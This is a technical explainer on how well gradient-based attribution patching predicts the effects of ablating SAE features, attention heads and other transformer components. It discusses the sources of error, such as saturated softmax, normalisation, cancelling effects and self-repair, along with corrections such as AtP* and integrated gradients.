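Guo and colleagues compared estimated and measured ablation effects in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one residual-stream SAE near the middle of each model. Their prompts came from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, adding two numbers or giving the last letter of a word. The ablation results cover seven to nine of these tasks per model. The metric was the log-probability of the correct answer, divided by its standard deviation within the task to make tasks comparable. They zeroed one feature at a time, at every position except the first token.

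They also tested an alternative prediction that uses no gradients. For each feature, they fitted a linear probe across prompts, which is a straight line that predicts the metric from how far the activation vector at the final token points along the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the probe's slope by the change that the ablation makes at the final token gives the probe-implied change. This method represents the common practice of choosing features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then ablating or steering them.

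| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature–prompt pairs | 1,795 | 10,727 | 29,180 | 1,782 |
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with measured effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
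| Correlation with measured effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The gradient gets the sign right for 91–97% of ablations with a nonzero effect. The probe gets 17–35% right, which is below chance mostly because of how the predictions are scored. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is off there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. When the probe predicted a non-negligible change in a feature's average effect, it agreed in sign with the gradient in 13 of 24 cases on GPT-2 and 17 of 20 on Llama. But its predictions were far too large, typically 7 to 11 times the gradient's where the two agreed in sign.

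The gradient predicts the size of an effect less consistently than its sign. Its correlation with the measured effects is above 0.9 on GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 on the two Gemma models, even though it nearly always gets the sign right on Gemma. A few badly missed large effects would be enough to produce this combination, because large values weigh heavily in a correlation, while a sign count treats every ablation equally.

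On Gemma-2-9B's task of naming a country's language, the average error of 0.082 standard deviations means misjudging the answer's probability by about 6% of its value. This average understates the error for features that were active, because it also includes pairs where the feature was off throughout the prompt and the estimate is trivially exact.

The scores were also more accurate when computed with each prompt's own gradient. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with the average gradient from other prompts with the same task, answer and length, the error doubled on GPT-2 and nearly quadrupled on Llama, but rose by only 10–20% on the Gemma models.

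These results don't contradict the underestimates that Marks and colleagues found, because Guo and colleagues tested no early layers. They also chose their features with a statistical method called FDFI rather than at random. The method is meant to find features whose activations help predict the model's output, while allowing for correlations between features.

### The "Turkish" example in numbers

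The gradient estimate was accurate for the "Turkish" feature described earlier. Zeroing the feature raised the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.14, and the gradient predicted a rise of 0.16. FDFI ranked this feature only 23rd of the 39 it selected for the task. Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first raised the log-probability by 0.011, compared with a predicted rise of 0.009.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the features picked using the gradient to beat those picked using FDFI. So the example illustrates the method but shouldn't count as evidence for it.

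In the same example, they zeroed ten features together on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", choosing features with large scores on other prompts. The ten predictions added up to a rise of 0.32 standard deviations, but the metric fell by 0.07. For FDFI's ten features, the predicted rise was 0.18 and the measured fall was 0.14. The estimates were close for the two features they also zeroed individually on this prompt, so scores can be accurate one at a time and still give the wrong sign when added up.

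### How far the straight line reaches

Steering lets an experimenter vary the size of the edit and see how large it can get before the estimate becomes unreliable. Guo and colleagues added multiples of a feature's decoder direction at the final token and compared the measured effect with the gradient's prediction. With very small steps, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly for all 380 feature–task combinations and explained over 99.9% of the variation in its size. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. Almost any smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance, so this result confirms little more than that the gradients are correct.

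A more useful test uses a step as large as the feature's maximum activation, which is about the most that an ablation could remove at one position. The gradient still had the right sign in 93–98% of cases, depending on the model and how the features were chosen. But in 4–24% of cases, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than 50%. With a step of five times the maximum activation, the share was 39–74%.

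Even these figures are probably kinder to the gradient than an ablation would be. Guo and colleagues steered each feature both up and down by the same step $\varepsilon$ and used the difference between the two results. A Taylor expansion of the metric along the feature's direction gives

$$\frac{m(\varepsilon) - m(-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon} = m'(0) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\,m'''(0) + \dots$$

where $m(0)$ is the metric on the unedited run. The curvature $m''$ has dropped out, because it shifts both results by the same amount. An ablation moves in only one direction, so the curvature stays in:

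$$\frac{m(-\varepsilon) - m(0)}{-\varepsilon} = m'(0) - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,m''(0) + \dots$$

Steering in both directions can therefore agree well with the gradient even when an ablation of the same size would not.

### Finding the features with the largest effects

Guo and colleagues also used the steering data to check how often the feature with the largest gradient estimate had the largest measured steering effect per unit of movement. They did this for the 28 combinations of model and task in which FDFI had preselected at least two candidate features. The last row gives the number of matches expected if the feature were chosen at random.

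| Ranked by | Step of one standard deviation | Step of one maximum activation | Step of five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 28 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random choice | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The gradient is clearly the best of these rankings at realistic step sizes, but it gets the sign right much more reliably than it finds the top feature. At a step of one maximum activation, it had the right sign for about 95% or more of these features but found the top one in only 57% of the combinations. A shortlist of several features would presumably do better, but this test counts only first place.

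Guo and colleagues then tested whether features chosen on some prompts have large effects on others. They chose up to ten features per task using four fifths of the prompts, then zeroed all of them together on the remaining fifth. The sets with the largest total attribution changed the metric by 0.47 standard deviations on GPT-2, 0.51 on Gemma-2-2B, 2.17 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.31 on Llama. The sets with the steepest probe slopes never changed it by more than 0.03. The difference is partly because features with steep slopes rarely fired on the new prompts, but the attribution sets still had larger effects on every model after dividing by the size of the edit.

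The attribution sets also beat sets chosen by correlation or by a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task (a slightly different 28, with at least three features each). The advantage over FDFI was less certain. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28, but FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44.

The attribution sets' win is not very surprising, since the selection rule maximises an estimate of the effect that the test measures. The test also shows that the effect carries over to new prompts and holds despite errors in the linear estimate. It can't show how many strong features the gradient missed, because that would require a comparison with sets chosen by exact ablation.

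### Why activation statistics are not enough

Guo and colleagues prove that no statistic computed only from activations and outputs can, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. The probe did badly on these models, though a better statistic might do well on them.

Suppose two features always fire together and with equal strength. In model A the metric equals the activation of feature 1, and in model B it equals the activation of feature 2. Both models produce the same activations and outputs on every natural prompt, so a correlation, regression or significance test will give the same result for both, however many prompts there are. But zeroing feature 1 reduces the metric to zero in model A and doesn't change it in model B.

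The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose the planned edit moves the activations partly in a direction in which they never vary across the recorded prompts. We can take any function that fits the recorded data and add a term that is zero on all the recorded activations and slopes as steeply as we like, up or down, in that direction. The new function fits the data just as well but predicts a different effect, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

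How often this applies depends on how much the prompts vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. The activations of eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions, but they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each token position. As a result, about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied.

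This comes from using such small groups of prompts, and more prompts would cover more directions. Guo and colleagues don't claim that natural text as a whole leaves these directions unexplored. But when all the prompts of a task are pooled, the probe mostly picks up differences between answers and prompt lengths. The proof also allows the model to be almost any smooth function, so stronger assumptions about the model could rule out some of the possibilities.

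The gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the model itself. In the two-feature example, the gradient for feature 1 is 1 in model A and 0 in model B, even though the recorded data are identical.

### Three reasons for the gap

The two predictions differed widely. For the features that FDFI selected, the gradient was typically 3–5% of the probe's slope. For features chosen for their steep probe slopes, those slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of small-step steering.

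Guo and colleagues show that the gap, averaged over prompts, always splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{probe-implied change} - \text{gradient estimate} = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The table lists a small example of each term and the exact average effect of the edit, which follows from the same formulas.

| Term responsible | Activations on the prompts | Metric | Edit | Probe-implied change | Gradient estimate | Exact effect |
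|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equal | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. If $x^3$ is observed at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The residual is zero if the metric is linear or the activations are normally distributed, but the activations of sparse features are far from normal.

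The omitted-variable term is the error from treating a correlate as a cause. The probe assigns feature 2's effect to feature 1 because the two always move together. The same term covers edits at token positions that the probe doesn't read. About 30–37% of the features that FDFI selected on GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a real attribution under zero ablation but a probe-implied change of about zero, nearly always because they never fired at the final token.

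The edit–gradient covariance is the averaging error from the previous section. In the example, the average edit (−1) times the average gradient (0.5) is −0.5, but the average of the products is −1. The covariance exceeded the product of the averages for 52% of features on GPT-2, 34% and 39% on the Gemma models, and 17% on Llama. It still explains little of the gap between the probe and the gradient, since the other two terms made up 89–98% of the total size of the three.

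In the last row of the table, the probe's prediction is exactly right and the gradient's is wrong by a factor of two. Zeroing the feature moves it from 2 to 0, and the probe's line happens to meet the curve at both points, while the gradient follows the slope at 2. The decomposition therefore explains why the two predictions differ, but not which is more accurate. Determining that requires measured interventions, and on the four real models the gradient is more accurate.

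A gradient can also measure how features affect a probe instead of the model, as in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). That paper scores the SAE features of GPT-2 small by their contribution to a separately trained probe, then ablates them and measures the model's own logit difference. If the scores and the ablation results disagree, the gradient may still be accurate, because the probe may rely on different features from the model. Such a comparison therefore doesn't test the attribution scores described here.

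### Older evidence from heads, layers and connections

Researchers compared estimates with exact patching for other model components before they did so for SAE features. The earlier results may not apply to features, because patching an attention head or a residual stream replaces a whole vector, while editing a feature moves the activation along a single direction.

Nanda ran the comparison on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads, for the heads' internal parts, such as queries, keys and attention patterns, and for the output of every whole layer except the MLP in layer 0. They were bad for that MLP and for the whole residual stream, although they still roughly showed where information moved between positions. Like Marks and colleagues, Nanda judged the match from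 scatter plots.

Nanda also compared the heads' rankings under the two methods, since a list of the top candidates doesn't require accurate effect sizes. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. A redundant head can get a high gradient score even if the model would compensate completely for a change to it. This kind of error seemed useful, because a researcher may well want to know about such a head.

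The weakest reported match is for edges, the connections through which one component feeds into another. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the edges of a small attention-only transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that the estimates were twice as large as the exact effects.

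That conclusion doesn't follow from the slope. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads:

$$0.531 = \sqrt{0.27} \times \frac{s_y}{s_x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s_y}{s_x} \approx 1.02$$

The estimates and the exact effects are therefore spread out by almost the same amount. If we swap the axes and fit the line again, the slope is $0.27 / 0.531 \approx 0.51$. Reading this slope as a ratio of sizes would make the exact effects about twice as large as the estimates, which contradicts the same reading of the first slope. We should expect a slope of about one half in both directions when two quantities have equal spread and a correlation of about one half. Similarly, very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are, and very tall children have parents who are, on average, shorter than they are, even though neither generation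 is taller overall.

The main result of this experiment is therefore the weak correlation, not a twofold bias. The ranking was still useful. Averaged over three tasks, the highest-scoring edges matched circuits that people had worked out by hand better than the edges from ACDC, a much slower method that relies on exact patching. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so this is weaker evidence than a match with measured effects would be.

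A few edges had estimates that were much too large. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the value on each of these edges from the original prompt's value to the other prompt's value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope overestimated the total change. The additional cases they plotted all involve edges from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Marks and colleagues found their worst estimates in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream, which are also close to the input, but those estimates were too small.

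## Why does a linear estimate fail in parts of a transformer?

When a curve rises steeply and then levels off, a linear estimate made on the steep part can overestimate the change, and one made on the flat part can underestimate it. Nanda lists five places where a transformer isn't linear: the softmax that sets attention weights, the multiplication of those weights by the information they carry, the activation functions of MLP neurons, the normalisation of the residual stream, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities.

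### Curvature and the size of the change

Taylor's theorem can also express the error using the curvature at the actual activation. Suppose a feature activation changes by $\Delta = f_i^{\text{base}} - f_i$. Let $g$ be the gradient at the actual activation, and let $\kappa$ be the curvature there, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Then

$$\text{ablation effect} = \Delta\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2 \kappa + \Phi$$

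The first term is the linear estimate, and the other two are its error. The remainder $\Phi$ is cubic, so it shrinks faster than the curvature term as the change gets smaller. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same decomposition for attention heads, neurons and whole activation vectors.

For the scores inside an attention head, the curvature term accounts for the linear estimate's entire error, with no remainder. The head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at the position that supplies it, and the score is their dot product. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers in place of vectors. An input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, so the score is 180, and setting the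 input to zero lowers it by 180. But the gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the linear estimate is a fall of 3 × 120 = 360, which is 180 too large. As a function of the input $x$, the score is $20x^2$, so its second derivative is 40 and the curvature term is ½ × 3² × 40 = 180, equal to the error.

Edin and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. This is exact when both factors come entirely from the input. But if a feature affects only the query, the attention score is linear in that feature and the ordinary gradient is already correct, so halving it makes the estimate half the true value. Zeroing a feature at one position changes both the query and the key only where that position attends to itself. Zeroing it throughout the prompt, as Guo and colleagues did, can change both for many pairs of positions.

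The ratio of the curvature term to the linear estimate is $\Delta\kappa/2g$, so the relative error grows in proportion to the change, and strongly active features tend to get the worst estimates. If two features have the same gradient and curvature but activations of 20 and 2, the relative error from curvature is ten times larger for the first.

Linear estimates are also less accurate for large components. Patching a component changes a whole vector by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and the curvature term becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where the matrix $H$ contains the metric's second derivatives. Zhang and Wang found median errors of 42–45% for the residual stream but only 4–7% for the output of a single attention head. Output size also affected accuracy among the heads. In GPT-2 Small, the estimate for one layer 4 head with a large output was 4.4 times too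 small, and the head ranked 27th by the estimate but 7th by its measured effect.

The error also depends on where the edit is made. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% for edits to a neuron's input and 6% for edits to its output, and only the neuron's activation function lies between the two. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream rather than to the neuron's own curvature, but this comparison suggests that the activation function contributes substantially to the error for edits made just before it.

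In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang observe that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, so specific causes are worth looking for.

### Saturated attention

An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores into positive weights that add up to one, then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. With two positions whose scores are $a$ and $b$, the weight on the first is

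$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The attention weight on the first of two positions is an S-shaped function of its score, flat at both ends. Suppose a feature raises that score from 0 to 6 while the competing score is 0. The weight on the first position is then 0.998. Removing the feature returns the score to 0 and lowers the weight to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. The slope at a score of 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, about 34 times too small.

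| Score held up by the feature | True fall in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.015 |

The true fall keeps growing with the score, while the estimate rises a little and then drops steeply, so the feature with the largest effect gets the lowest estimate of the four. At a score of 6, adding the curvature term raises the estimate by 0.044, to only 0.059. Most of the error is in the remainder, because the curve bends sharply far from the starting point.

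The linear estimate also fails at the other end of the curve, where a position has almost no attention weight. The slope there is close to zero, so the estimate is tiny even for an edit big enough to give the position a large weight. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 6 for a weight of 0.0025.

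When the score starts in the middle of the curve, the linear estimate has the opposite error and is too large. If patching raises the score from 0 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.25, so the estimated rise in the weight is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. The true rise is 0.498, and a rise of 1.5 is impossible because no weight can exceed one.

The error from treating the softmax as linear depends on how much of an effect passes through the attention weights. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching a whole activation vector had 90% of its usual effect with the attention weights frozen, so the softmax played a fairly small part. Interventions along learned directions depended much more on the attention weights.

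Other parts of the model saturate as well. A neuron with a very negative input has an output near zero and hardly responds to small changes in that input. Even the metric can saturate. Suppose a feature keeps the logit of "are" 6 above the logit of "is", and all other tokens have negligible probability. Removing the feature lowers $\log P(\text{"are"})$ by 0.69, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.015. For the logit difference, which falls by 6, the linear estimate is exact. This is a good reason to use a logit difference when the prompt has a natural wrong answer, although Kramár and colleagues warn that the result depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks.

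### Recomputing the softmax

Computing a softmax takes very little work, so Kramár and colleagues stopped approximating it. Their method, AtP\*, finds the exact attention weights after a query or key changes, and treats only the rest of the model as linear:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_k (w_k' - w_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the original weight on position $k$ and $w_k'$ is the weight after the change. In the example, the weights go from 0.998 and 0.002 to 0.5 and 0.5. If the metric's gradient is 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second, the estimated effect is −0.995, whereas the ordinary estimate would be −0.030.

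Changing a query affects the attention weights at only one position, so recomputing the weights for every query in turn takes about as much computation as attention in one forward pass. Keys are harder because every later position uses them. Recomputing every softmax for every changed key would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt length.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. When one score changes, the other weights keep the same proportions to one another, so the new weight on position $t$ depends only on its old weight and the change in its score, $\Delta a_t$:

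$$w_t' = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} + \Delta a_t\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from before. In the example, the logarithm is 6 and the score changes by −6, which gives $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. With this shortcut, the repair for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. It corrects only the softmax that the changed query or key enters directly, so it does not fix saturation in later layers.

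### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, because the vector it adds to the residual stream is still there at the end, and indirectly, through the later layers that process that vector. These two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a component contributes 1.0 to the metric directly and −0.9 indirectly, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The same error of 0.09 would hardly matter if the true total were 1.9.

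An error in the other direction would give −0.81 and a total of 0.19, which is nearly twice the true value but would not hide the component.

GradDrop, the second part of AtP\*, disrupts this kind of cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. For each layer, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, which removes every path through the layer. This gives each component $L$ estimates in a model with $L$ layers. Kramár and colleagues sum the absolute values of these estimates and divide by $L - 1$ instead of $L$, because the estimate is always zero when the component's own layer is blocked.

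Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. This matches the true total only by coincidence, since the same calculation for a 24-layer model gives about 0.05. GradDrop helps move a hidden component back up the ranking, but it doesn't measure the component's effect.

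The correction requires $L$ extra backward passes, where $L$ is the number of layers. They all use the same forward pass, and reusing intermediate results reduces the computation to about $(L+1)/2$ full backward passes. For a 60-layer model, that is still about 30, compared with one for the basic method.

Averaging over prompts makes GradDrop less necessary. Cancellation hides a component only if its direct and indirect effects nearly balance, which varies by prompt. If the indirect effect on another prompt is −0.5, the total effect is 0.5, and the same 10% error still gives an estimate of 0.45. An average of absolute estimates over many prompts will usually reveal the component. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs of prompts, but not for larger sets.

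To check whether cancellation was to blame, AtP* examined three neurons in Pythia-12B that the basic method had ranked far too low and GradDrop had moved up. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the cancelling effects must both have been indirect.

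### How AtP\* performed

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of experiments covered MLP neurons, and the other covered the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads. Both treated each token position separately. The prompts included a pair about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, a pair about who received a drink, two unrelated pieces of ordinary text, and two larger sets of 100 and 120 pairs.

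A method scored well if a researcher could find the components with the largest true effects in few forward passes by running exact patches in the order the method ranked the components. The count included the compute used for the ranking itself. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives that used only exact patching, such as testing components in random order or patching them in groups. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated texts than on the matched prompts.

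The softmax repair further improved the ranking of attention components. On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, many of the components that plain attribution patching had ranked too low were queries and keys that could substantially change an attention weight, as expected from saturation. GradDrop made a smaller difference there, but it raised the rankings of the worst-ranked neurons. Its upfront computation made AtP\* score worse on the summary measure whenever few components needed this correction.

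These tests are good evidence about ranking, but Kramár and colleagues didn't measure how close the estimates were to the true effects or count components that ranked too high. They discussed SAEs as a possible application but didn't test any. AtP\* did noticeably worse on the drink task when they patched in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

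### Normalisation

A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP layer, and again before the logits. Removing a large component usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components get larger.

Suppose one component supplies the 4 in the two-dimensional vector (3, 4), and everything else supplies the 3. The vector's length is 5, so scaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing that component leaves (3, 0), which scales to (1, 0). The table compares this result with two estimates. The second estimate treats the length as a constant during the backward pass.

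| | Everything else | Removed component |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After the removal, exact | 1.00 | 0 |
| After the removal, ordinary gradient | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| After the removal, length held fixed | 0.60 | 0 |

The ordinary estimate is accurate for everything else but far off for the component itself. Enlarging the component also lengthens the whole vector, which offsets much of the gain, so the slope near the starting point is small. Holding the length fixed, as Nanda proposed, gives an exact estimate for the component but misses the rescaling of everything else. If the component supplied 0.3 instead of 4, both estimates would be within 0.005 of the true value in both columns.

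Nanda's main concern was patching the whole residual stream. In the extreme case, the new vector has the same length as the old one but points the opposite way, so the normalised vector reverses. The ordinary gradient is zero along the vector's own direction, so the estimated change is zero. If the gradient is computed with the length held fixed, the estimate is exact.

Holding the length fixed makes the estimate worse for some small edits. If an edit only shortens the whole vector by 10%, normalisation undoes the change. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no effect, but the fixed-length version predicts a fall of 10%. Kramár and colleagues compared the two versions mathematically for a model that only normalises its input. Holding the length fixed helped in nearly every case where the old and new vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, but often hurt when they were closer. They expected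 it to be unhelpful for almost all the small components they studied, but left testing this to others.

Edin and colleagues also hold the length fixed, but to measure what a component contributes before the rescaling. They count the ordinary gradient's response to the rescaling as a source of underestimates. But an exact ablation includes the rescaling, so holding the length fixed moves the estimate away from what an ablation measures.

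### Self-repair

When a researcher removes one part of a language model, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer and found that another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages a network to learn backups by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

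*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour for individual attention heads on ordinary text, across several families of models. Rushing and Nanda compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

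Normalisation causes some of this. Suppose a head in the last layer has a direct effect $D$, and nothing after it responds except the final normalisation. If the scaling factor goes from $S$ to $S'$ when the head is gone, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation raised the ratio above 1 every time, and replacing the head's output with its value from unrelated text did so about 91% of the time. The gradient includes the derivative of the scaling factor, so it can account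 for this kind of repair when the change is small.

The response of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small is harder to estimate from a gradient. Ablating a name mover head, which copies the right name to the output, changes the backup heads' attention patterns. But slightly weakening a name mover might barely affect the backup heads, and the gradient only measures the effect of a slight change.

As an invented example, let $a$ be the strength of a name mover, from 0 to 1, and let the metric be

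$$m = a + 0.7\,(1-a)^4$$

where the second term comes from the backup heads. At full strength the backup term is zero, and so are its slope and curvature. The linear estimate is therefore a fall of 1 when the name mover is removed. The metric actually falls from 1 to 0.7, so the estimate is more than three times too large. Measuring the curvature at full strength wouldn't reveal the problem either.

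Attention can also compensate within a single head. Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and supply the same information. Lowering one score moves weight to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to either score is then close to zero, even though the two positions together are essential. The gradient still correctly estimates the effect of ablating either score alone, because removing just one doesn't change the output.

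Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. It uses a flatter softmax during the backward pass, which shifts weight to positions with different information and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also halves the gradients of products and holds the normalisation length fixed. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to predict the effects of patching single components, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, as we should expect from a method designed to estimate joint effects.

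None of these changes makes a single gradient reliable for backup heads. GradDrop may help somewhat, because one of its backward passes blocks the layer that compensates. A researcher has to ablate a name mover and its backups together to measure their combined effect.

### Do SAE features have the same problems?

Linear estimates should fail for SAE features too, because these nonlinearities are all in the layers after the edit. A later softmax responds to a change in the residual stream in the same way whether an attention head or an SAE feature caused it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the model normalises the full combination of features, so applying the normalisation to each feature separately is only an approximation. If the downstream quantity is another SAE feature, the selection threshold also matters, and Li found that features entering the selection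 after an intervention were hard to predict.

The likely size of the errors for SAE features is less clear. Of the components tested, a neuron's output is probably the closest to an SAE feature, because it multiplies a fixed vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, just as a feature activation multiplies a decoder direction. The median error for neuron outputs in Zhang and Wang's tests was only 4–6%, which suggests that the errors for SAE features may also be small. But an SAE describes the activation with far fewer active features than there are neurons, so each active feature probably carries a larger share of the vector. Ablating one would then change the activation more, and the linear estimate is less accurate for larger changes.

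Zhang and Wang also tested SAE features directly, in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before layers 5 and 9. They used 50 prompts in which the model has to choose between two names, and compared the linear estimate with exact patching for about 2,500 features per layer. The correlation was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, so all the causes of error together barely weakened the linear relationship. However, GPT-2 Small is a small model and the task is well studied. Guo and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.6 on the Gemma models.

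Researchers have measured large errors for SAE features in some parts of a transformer and almost none in others, but none of these experiments separates saturation from cancellation, normalisation or self-repair. Saturation would explain why averaged gradients worked better for Marks and colleagues in the early layers, but so would other kinds of curvature.

Applying the AtP\* softmax repair to features would also take more computation than applying it to queries and keys. A residual-stream feature can affect the queries and keys of every head in every later layer, so the repair needs a separate calculation for each connection between a feature and a head. Using Kramár and colleagues' formula for the extra computation, such connections take about 72 times as many multiplications as the plain linear estimate for a 1,024-token prompt, with 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream and 64 in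 each key.

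## How does averaging gradients along a path help when a feature is saturated?

A gradient taken where a curve is flat doesn't show how steep the curve is elsewhere. Integrated gradients (IG) addresses this by moving the feature from its baseline to its actual value in steps and averaging the gradients taken at each step. When one feature moves alone, the average gives its exact ablation effect, apart from the error due to using a limited number of steps. To save computation, researchers usually move all of an SAE's features together, and the scores can then differ from the ablation effects no matter how many steps they use.

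### Definition and origin

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to find which inputs, such as the pixels of an image, account for a network's output. They illustrate the problem with a single-input network, $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of zero, even though setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which matches the drop in output.

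For an input $\mathbf{x}$ with many coordinates and a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$, the general formula is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the coordinates move together in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The scores add up to $F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called completeness. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness lets us read each score as a contribution to the change in the output.

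Economists know the formula as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, from a 1974 book, and use it to divide the cost of a joint project among the people who need it. Each person pays for their own demand at a marginal cost averaged over all the project's sizes, from nothing to full scale.

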